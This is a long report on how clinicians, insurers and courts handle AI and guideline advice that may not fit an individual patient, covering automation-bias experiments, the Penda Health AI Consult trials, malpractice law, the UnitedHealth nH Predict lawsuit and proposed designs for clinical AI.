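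Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines on medicines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Adherence among doctors and their close relatives was 3.8 percentage points lower, after adjusting for recorded differences between the groups. If people departed from guidelines because they didn't know or understand them, doctors and their families should have followed them more closely.

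Ignorance therefore can't fully explain departures from guidelines. Doctors may adapt guidelines more carefully for themselves and their relatives, or know that some recommendations rest on weak evidence. But they could also be overconfident about their own health, or have easier access to drugs that guidelines advise against. The main comparison measured adherence, not health, so it can't show whether the families benefited.

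Doctors may have good reasons to doubt some guidelines and still be poor at choosing which patients should be exceptions. The blood thinner study bears more directly on overrides because it compared those choices with estimated benefits.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept a computer's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research on older decision support systems and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

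Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly, and the least experienced did almost as well. When it was wrong, the most experienced group classified 46% correctly and the least experienced 20%.

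Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, who diagnosed the cause of sudden breathing failure in invented patients. Without help, they made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw images of the chest X-ray that highlighted the areas behind the model's prediction. These images did not reliably protect them from the bad advice, even when the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

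The biased model's advice harmed doctors' performance almost four times as much as the standard model's advice helped it. If those effects held in practice, a tool that behaved like the biased model for more than about a fifth of patients would make doctors perform worse overall. However, these were older image-reading models, and doctors may react differently to a language model that explains its reasons in fluent prose.

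In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how mistakes in AI advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received advice without mistakes. The mistakes misled doctors despite their training, though the experiment couldn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

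Other experiments suggest that doctors sometimes make too little use of good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors difficult diagnostic cases and let half of them consult GPT-4. These doctors scored 76%, while those who used only ordinary references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than the others and roughly the same as the model alone.

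So doctors can trust a computer too much or too little. A hospital that encourages more overrides will prevent some automation bias but also lose some good advice, unless its doctors can tell good advice from bad. Doctors may also worry about liability for overriding advice that turns out to be right. In all these experiments, the cases were written descriptions or images, and the researchers had already settled the answers. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, but may have only ten minutes for the appointment.

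### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested AI Consult, a language model tool, with real patients. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and looks for mistakes. Penda's staff are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from 2024. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final notes.

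Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits and let more than half of the harmful recommendations through. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how often the clinicians would have made the same mistakes alone. The doctors judged that the tool's advice on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of visits. These must have included at least 101 of the 115 visits with harmful advice, so agreement with guidelines did not reliably indicate that the advice was safe.

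The second version runs automatically and uses traffic-light colours. Green means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

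A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After staff had a month to get used to AI Consult, clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda measured this as the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. For clinicians without access to the tool, it ran in the background and recorded the warnings they would have seen.

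| Period | Left in red, with AI Consult | Left in red, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| End of the study | 20% | 40% |

The fall came after Penda made the software faster and more reliable and began coaching clinicians. It also sent each clinician their own rate and a comparison with colleagues' rates. Clinicians seemed to learn from the warnings as well. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the share hardly changed among those without it.

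The warnings usually identified visits with real problems. The panel found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. For tests and scans, however, the colour was unrelated to the panel's ratings. These figures include clinicians who never saw the warnings, so they measure how well the tool recognised poor care, not how often clinicians were wrong to override it.

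Some overrides were clearly reasonable. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything and couldn't keep medicine down. The vomiting justified an exception to the usual advice, and the tool had that information. Other clinicians asked Penda to update the tool with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure.

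Leaving the warning about the injection unresolved would still have counted against the clinician in Penda's figures. A low rate of visits left in red may mean that clinicians correct their mistakes, or that they give in to bad warnings. Before it began coaching, Penda had checked the red alerts and found them generally good. Even so, a manager who rewards low rates should check a sample of the remaining overrides, or careful clinicians may stop making exceptions.

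Some deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's warnings. In one visit, a baby had fever, vomiting and low oxygen, and the tool repeatedly advised checking the baby's breathing and giving oxygen. The baby died. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings, because this happened early in the study, when warnings did not always appear properly. Penda's staff found no safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

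The improvement in care is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The panel could judge only what clinicians had written, and those with AI Consult wrote longer notes. More complete notes can make the same care look better. The panel's doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, agreeing only somewhat more than chance would predict. Visits were also longer with the tool, typically lasting 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

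About a week after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' later behaviour is also an unreliable measure of good care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had expected medicine and got it.

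### Better plans, but no healthier patients

A later, larger trial in 16 Penda clinics tested the effect on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The clinicians received no extra incentives to follow its advice. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a harmful mistake or death.

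| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group and 8.6% of the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients, though a modest benefit remains possible.

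Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis rose by a similar amount. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or at starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

Better plans may have had little effect on failures because almost all the patients recovered anyway. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, a 13% cut in failures would spare fewer than 3 patients in 1,000, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 10. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Some of the better ratings may again have come from better notes.

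The trial gives the most detailed evidence so far on how clinicians respond to a language model's warnings. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, reviewers rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The reviewers considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified. That figure covers every response to the advice, including following it, so it does not mean that about 72% of overrides were wrong. The reviewers found 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. At least 484 of the unjustified decisions therefore came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Many of these clinicians may have followed only part of a good recommendation,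 for example by prescribing the right drug without arranging a test.

If clinicians had rejected advice at random, only about 4% of the advice they rejected would have been unsafe or inappropriate. To pass Meehl's test, they would have needed either a far higher percentage than that or knowledge about the patient that the notes left out. Models newer than GPT-4o probably give less bad advice, which would make the test even harder to pass.

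### What nobody has measured

No study so far seems to have estimated whether patients are better off when clinicians override current, correctly applied advice for reasons specific to the patient. Research on alerts rarely measures patients' health. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes.

Researchers' counts of harm are one-sided. The Boston study recorded adverse events after doctors gave a drug despite a warning. It did not estimate what would have happened if they had withheld the drug, such as how many patients would have been left in pain because of a mistaken allergy record. Without that estimate, researchers can find that an override was harmful or harmless, but not that it helped the patient.

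Studies also seldom record the reasons for an override in enough detail. A doctor who enters "will monitor" may have thought the guideline was outdated, thought the patient was an exception, or only wanted to dismiss the alert.

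## What does the law require when standard advice does not fit the patient?

A doctor who overrides the software may have to justify the decision in court if the patient is harmed. To win a negligence claim, the patient normally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused an injury. Neither a bad outcome nor a departure from a guideline proves negligence.

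### Custom, guidelines and reasonable care

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by professional custom, meaning what doctors in the same field usually do. *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes case law that refers to "customary and proper methods" of diagnosis and treatment. An expert witness for either side can cite a guideline as evidence of those methods, and the opposing expert can reply that it was out of date, relied on weak studies or didn't cover patients like this one. Following a guideline therefore helps a doctor's defence but doesn't guarantee its success.

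In the 1990s, Maine tried to strengthen the protection. Doctors in four specialties could defend themselves by showing that they had followed listed guidelines, and patients could not use the same guidelines against them. Doctors hardly ever used this defence.

Custom can also protect doctors whose care was wrong for the individual. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not tested her for it earlier because the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. About 1 in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court found the doctors negligent even though they had followed custom, because the test was cheap and harmless. Critics have attacked the decision ever since, and few courts have followed it. The judges were considering one injured patient, but doctors would have to test thousands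 of healthy people to find a patient like her.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has since moved some way in the same direction. It publishes "restatements" that summarise American case law and sometimes try to improve it. In May 2024, it approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which defines reasonable care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, part of a law school casebook, explains that customary practice informs this standard but doesn't determine it.

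A jury could therefore decide that a common practice was not good enough. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, the restatement also endorses evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how courts should handle their uneven quality. Under this approach, a doctor who started healthy 65-year-olds on aspirin in 2023 could not defend this only by showing that colleagues still did so. But a restatement is not binding law. Patient Safety Learning's *A new legal standard for medical malpractice in the USA* (2025) notes that states may adopt it at different times and to varying degrees.

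English law allows for disagreement between doctors. Under the *Bolam* test, from 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the treatment, even if most doctors would have chosen another. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. In a 2019 case about knee surgery, the High Court held that a departure from NICE guidance may call for an explanation but isn't in itself evidence of negligence.

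English doctors must also tell patients about important risks and reasonable alternatives, as the UK Supreme Court decided in *Montgomery* (2015). In *McCulloch* (2023), the same court held that the *Bolam* test determines which alternatives count as reasonable. A doctor therefore doesn't have to mention a treatment that responsible colleagues would also have ruled out for that patient.

### Following or rejecting the AI

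In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out how American negligence law would probably treat a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. Advice is "standard" here if it matches the accepted standard of care.

| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No injury | Injury, and probably liability |
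| Standard | No | Injury, but probably no liability | No injury |
| Non-standard | Yes | No injury | Injury, but probably no liability |
| Non-standard | No | Injury, and probably liability | No injury |

When a patient is injured, the doctor's liability depends on whether the treatment was standard, not on whether the AI was right. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned, but this use would also help patients the least.

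It isn't always obvious which row of the table applies. OpenEvidence's advice for the 87-year-old with swollen ankles followed heart failure guidelines, so it looks standard. But if her doctor had followed it and she had collapsed from dehydration, an expert could have testified that a competent doctor would have recognised the swelling as a side effect of diltiazem. The individual plan may therefore have been the standard of care for her.

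A doctor who follows a chatbot's outdated advice, such as the 2016 aspirin recommendation, is giving non-standard care, even if the advice sounds standard. The doctor is responsible for knowing the current guidance, and blaming the chatbot is unlikely to be a complete defence.

Few courts have ruled on injuries from medical AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about older software. Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 51 American cases in which software was linked to physical injury. They expect patients to have difficulty suing developers, partly because it is hard to identify a specific design defect in a complex model and propose a better design. If so, patients will have more reason to sue the doctor or hospital.

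### What mock jurors think

Jurors may not reason as the table predicts. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice. Versions of the story differed in whether the AI recommended standard care and whether the doctor accepted its advice, but the patient was harmed in all of them.

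When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they showed no similar preference for a doctor who rejected the advice. This finding is more encouraging for tailored advice than the results in the table, because participants didn't clearly prefer the doctor who kept to the usual dose.

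Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

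Overruling a correct AI raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by 13 to 17 percentage points. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, that share fell by 2 to 6 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to be more lenient if they also learned how often the AI was wrong, so a hospital's records of false alarms could matter in court.

These participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of a doctor's chance of losing a case, though the differences between groups are still informative.

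Juries also see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. Suppose a doctor dismisses 100 warnings, of which 95 are false alarms. Only the other five can lead to a claim that the doctor ignored a correct warning. If one does, the jury will learn that the warning was correct, but it may never hear about the 95 false alarms the doctor was right to dismiss.

### When the defensible choice is worse for the patient

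The law can give a doctor an incentive to choose a worse treatment. In an invented example, the guideline's treatment seriously harms 4% of patients like the one being treated, while a tailored plan seriously harms 3%. If injured patients successfully sue 10% of the time after guideline care and 40% of the time after a departure from it, the doctor's risk of losing a case is 0.4% with the guideline and 1.2%, three times as high, with the safer tailored plan.

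Some evidence indicates that doctors respond to legal standards. Frakes (2013) studied US states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom. The gap between those states' treatment rates and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%, with no sign that care got worse. This suggests that the law can move practice towards the average, which helps patients whose doctors were outliers for no good reason but may not help patients who needed unusual treatment.

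A developer that expects its software's advice to be examined in court also has a reason to make the software repeat a guideline, even if the patient's record suggests something else. It has a reason to warn about every possible danger too, because it is easier to blame for a missed warning than for a needless one. The doctor then has more false alarms to dismiss, and risks appearing careless if a dismissed warning turns out to be right.

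A doctor's best protection when departing from a guideline is probably a note made at the time. If a frail patient stops a statin, the doctor could record the patient's life expectancy, the alternatives they discussed and what the patient chose. That would be much more persuasive than writing only "will monitor".

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers can also apply an average to a patient it doesn't fit, by paying for only as much care as similar patients needed. This is the central allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional federal insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, based on similar past patients.

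The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, disregarded what patients' own doctors recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from the program's predictions. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

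The plaintiffs also allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against denied claims. This figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, about 0.2% according to the complaint. We can infer little from it about the rest, though many people have repeated it as a "90% error rate". Successful appeals are also not unique to nH Predict. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

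UnitedHealth denies the central claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning what patients will need when they go home. Care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program.

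The same filing acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's stay. A review can lead to an extension or to a referral to a physician who may end coverage. The program could therefore influence when patients face a possible denial, even if no physician sees its prediction. Evidence would be needed to show whether it did so unfairly.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation.

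The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company can withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the program. The order cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the program contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also took over the reviews, so the program may not have caused all of it.

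The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for insurance that promised review by clinicians. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add the defence that customers can't challenge premiums already filed with regulators. The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to request permission to do so, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change, because in September the court told both sides to propose new deadlines.

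### Rules that require an individual decision

Since January 2024, a rule from the agency that runs Medicare has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The agency explained in February 2024 guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care. But the plan can't end the care based on the prediction alone, and must reassess the patient's condition first.

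The rule requires more of insurers than negligence law requires of doctors, since a plan can't defend a denial by showing that most similar patients would have gone home by then. But enforcing it is mainly the agency's job, and it is of limited use to the plaintiffs in Minnesota. Their denials date from 2022 to March 2024, so some came before the rule took effect. Their contract claims also survived only because the court can resolve them from the insurance documents, without applying the federal standards.

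Since January 2025, California has required an insurer's AI to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and has prohibited it from relying solely on group data. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Maryland has a similar law, Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one.

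Such a law would not have protected Lokken even if Wisconsin, where he lived, had passed one. Federal law overrides almost all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from rules on licensing and solvency. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly.

Requiring a physician to make the decision may achieve little if the physician has no time to consider it. Potter describes a separate lawsuit that accuses the insurer Cigna of letting its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor's signature on such a denial would not show that anyone had considered the patient. Regulators could learn more by checking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

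### Who should pay when the AI is wrong?

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms a patient. The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that protecting patients requires each of them to answer for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

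The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's losses. Under such a clause, a hospital might have to pay for a harmful mistake in software it could not inspect or change. The patient could still sue the developer, but the developer would have less reason to fix the software if the hospital paid the damages.

The AMA has an obvious interest in reducing doctors' liability, and its framework has no legal force. Still, its main idea of holding each party responsible for what it controls is reasonable. A developer is best placed to fix an outdated guideline in its software, a hospital to install the correction, and a doctor to notice that the patient is frail. Holding each responsible for that task would give all of them a reason to act.

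The framework would be harder to apply when several parties contribute to a failure. Suppose a chatbot recommends a superseded drug, the hospital has ignored an update and the doctor overlooks the patient's kidney disease. The developer could fairly reply that it never saw the patient and that the doctor had the final decision. The patient's lawyer might worry about suing three defendants who all blame each other. Neither developers nor patients' lawyers seem to have given a detailed public response to the framework so far.

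Doctors are asking for more legal protection, as the title *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) indicates. A shield would reduce doctors' legal risk when they use AI, but injured patients would bear more of the cost unless developers or hospitals took on the liability. The public may not welcome a shield, since 66% of the public and 57% of doctors in a 2021 survey by Khullar and colleagues thought the doctor should be liable for an error made with medical AI.

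The European Union has put more of the responsibility on developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a missing update if the update was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. No court has yet decided whether advice based on a superseded clinical guideline is such a defect.

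## What should the AI do when the guideline and the patient disagree?

Liability rules determine who pays for bad advice, but they don't determine what a good system should advise. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has taken low-dose aspirin for 15 years. She has never had a heart attack, has had one minor bleed, and fears a stroke. The 2022 US advice is against starting aspirin at her age, so it doesn't directly cover whether she should stop. There are five main proposals for how AI should handle a patient like her, and a system could combine several.

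### Follow the current guideline exactly

One proposal is to make the software apply the guideline without mistakes and leave it no room to improvise. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, present a system called MedDEx, which splits the work between a language model and coded rules:

1. The language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts, such as whether a tumour has been removed. For some facts it can enter "unknown".
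2. Ordinary program code works out whatever follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and then follows the guideline's decision tree to the treatments it permits.
3. The language model writes a plan from those treatments and the matching guideline text.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules, which the researchers checked against the source guidelines and froze before testing. The same facts always lead to the same branch of the decision tree. If a plan is wrong, a reviewer can find out whether the model misread the record, the code took the wrong branch, or the final text didn't follow the branch.

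The researchers tested MedDEx with small open models on 7,458 cases built from 440 guidelines. With Qwen3-8B, its recommendations scored 96.3 out of 100 for agreement with the guideline. Qwen3-8B alone scored 83.2, and the best competing method scored 83.7. MedDEx needed about two model calls per case, while systems in which several AI "specialists" confer needed 17 to 21.

Given the same facts and the correct stage, the code chose the same treatment pathway as the patient's own doctor in 79.9% of cases in a set of real lung cancer records. The language model did so in 59.5% at best, and telling it to reason step by step didn't help.

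Reading the record was much harder than following the rules. MedDEx got the exact cancer stage right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. When the researchers replaced the fixed list of facts with a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model, the code's agreement with doctors' pathways fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. The rules count distant spread only if the record confirms it, so an uncertain scan could send a patient with advanced cancer down a branch for early disease. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that declines to answer when facts are missing.

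Strict rules also can't account for a fact that nobody put on the list, such as the order in which the 87-year-old with swollen ankles started her medicines. And they are only as current as their source. Lu and colleagues took some of their rules from the decision trees in MedGUIDE, the 2025 test in which fewer than half of the lung cancer answers still matched current guidelines.

Defenders of strict rules can reply that a visible rule is easier to correct than a language model's memory, and that the exceptions doctors make often don't help patients. Lu and colleagues limit their conclusion to decisions whose factors "can be named and checked". Many cancer treatment decisions meet that condition, but a patient's fear of a stroke is harder to put into a decision tree.

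### Name the exceptions and leave the choice to the clinician

A more cautious system would give the current recommendation with its date and strength, list the facts that might make this patient an exception, and leave the decision to the clinician. Doctors' organisations favour a similar division of labour. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association, in its August 2026 framework, insists that doctors remain central to care. The framework makes physicians responsible for "decisions that reflect each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals" (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

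The best reason to leave the choice to a clinician is that they can find out things missing from the record. A list of possible exceptions also directs their attention to facts they can check, which makes an override based on a vague impression less likely.

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler attacked the assumption behind this. In the copy on the Khosla Ventures website, they argue that AI alone will probably do better at medicine's "cognitive" work, such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, than doctors working with or without AI. Medical Economics quotes their claim that people meant to correct the AI's errors are likely to make its performance worse.

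Research outside medicine gives this some support. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the people and increase it when the people were better.

Most comparisons of doctors and AI give both the same written case, so the doctor can't examine the patient. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but notes that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth of medical practice. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about medical technology, expects AI eventually to summarise messy real cases accurately. His objection in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) is that the essay neglects what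 doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

The results from other fields suggest a way to design the exception list. If the AI is better at applying rules and the doctor is better at finding facts, the software should ask the doctor whether a specific exception applies, such as whether this patient has ever had a stent, rather than whether the recommendation seems right.

### Ask for missing facts, or decline to advise

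A system could also work out which unknown facts could change its advice, ask for them before making a recommendation, and refuse to make one if nobody can supply them.

Patients often leave out important information. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 British adults worked through invented medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, describes the same problem in research on patients and chatbots.

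But a model has to recognise when it lacks the information to answer well. MediQ (Li et al., 2024) gave models only part of a patient's history and let them request more. Simply telling them to ask questions made their answers worse. Estimating a model's confidence before letting it answer improved accuracy by roughly a fifth, but accuracy remained below what the model achieved with all the information at the start. GPT-4o's high confidence in its wrong advice to stop medicines points to the same weakness.

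Too many questions would make the system useless in a ten-minute appointment, and a refusal can leave a patient with no advice. A developer can reduce both problems by limiting the questions to those whose answers would change the recommendation. For common decisions, the developer could write the questions by hand, so that the system wouldn't depend on the model to identify what information is missing.

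### Estimate this patient's own benefit and harm

A system could start from the patient rather than the guideline by calculating the patient's risk of each outcome without the drug, applying the relative effects found in trials, and weighing the results by how much the patient minds each outcome.

Selak and colleagues (2019) studied 245,028 New Zealanders aged 30 to 79 who had no known cardiovascular disease. For each person, they estimated whether, over five years, aspirin would prevent more cardiovascular events than the number of major bleeds it would cause.

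| How bad is a cardiovascular event? | Women with a net benefit | Men with a net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as one major bleed | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| As bad as two major bleeds | 21.4% | 40.7% |

A single rule for everyone would have been wrong for some of these people under either assumption. When the weight given to a cardiovascular event was doubled, the number of women who would benefit also rose more than eightfold, so a system that did not show patients this weight would be making their decision for them.

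The calculation depends on accurate risk estimates. Kaul and Khurshid note that predictions are safe to use in decisions only if they are well calibrated, which is difficult to achieve and to verify. The usual tools may not apply to patients like the 82-year-old. The American PREVENT equations, for example, only go up to age 79.

Supporters of individual estimates can answer that the trial average is an uncertain estimate for the patient too. A system could show a range and recommend a treatment only if the whole range favoured it. For many patients it would have to report that the choice is close, which is useful to know and sometimes all the evidence supports.

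### Learn from what happened to patients

Kaul and Khurshid want to change what medical models learn before they give advice. Doctors spend years in hospitals observing how patients respond to treatment, whereas medical AI learns about treatment mostly from text. Kaul and Khurshid surveyed about 20 recent models and found only four that were trained on records of both treatments and later outcomes. All four were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and processed coded health records instead of language.

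One proposal is to train medical AI more on long-term patient records and test whether it can predict the results of randomised trials. An available dataset covers about 400,000 critical care patients before, during and after intensive care. If this training worked, AI could help write guidelines as well as read them, and might detect prescribing cascades and other patterns that guideline panels rarely address.

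Kaul and Khurshid also show why agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for outcomes. In OpenAI's HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether each of 5,105 answers was factually accurate, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Nobody had checked the judgements against an independent source. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that the same pattern of agreement could arise whether GPT-4.1 was right 66.2% or 100% of the time.

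The main danger of learning from health records is that doctors don't choose treatments at random. For example, a model trained on the nursing-home records that prompted the RETREAT-FRAIL trial might have learned that reducing blood pressure drugs saves lives, but the trial did not confirm this.

Kaul and Khurshid propose testing the model against trials, which a model that learned this false lesson would fail. This is a good safeguard where trials exist and the model has had no access to their results. But few trials include frail people in their eighties, and even fewer test what happens when patients stop a drug. Kaul and Khurshid also concede that most record databases aren't ready for training on this scale, and they expect the shift to take years.

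### Five answers about one woman's aspirin

The best trial evidence for the 82-year-old comes from ASPREE, which gave aspirin or a placebo to 19,114 healthy older people, most of them Australians aged 70 or over. The table shows the results over nearly five years.

| Outcome per 1,000 people | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke, caused by a blocked artery | 15 | 17 |
| Bleeding in or around the brain | 11 | 8 |
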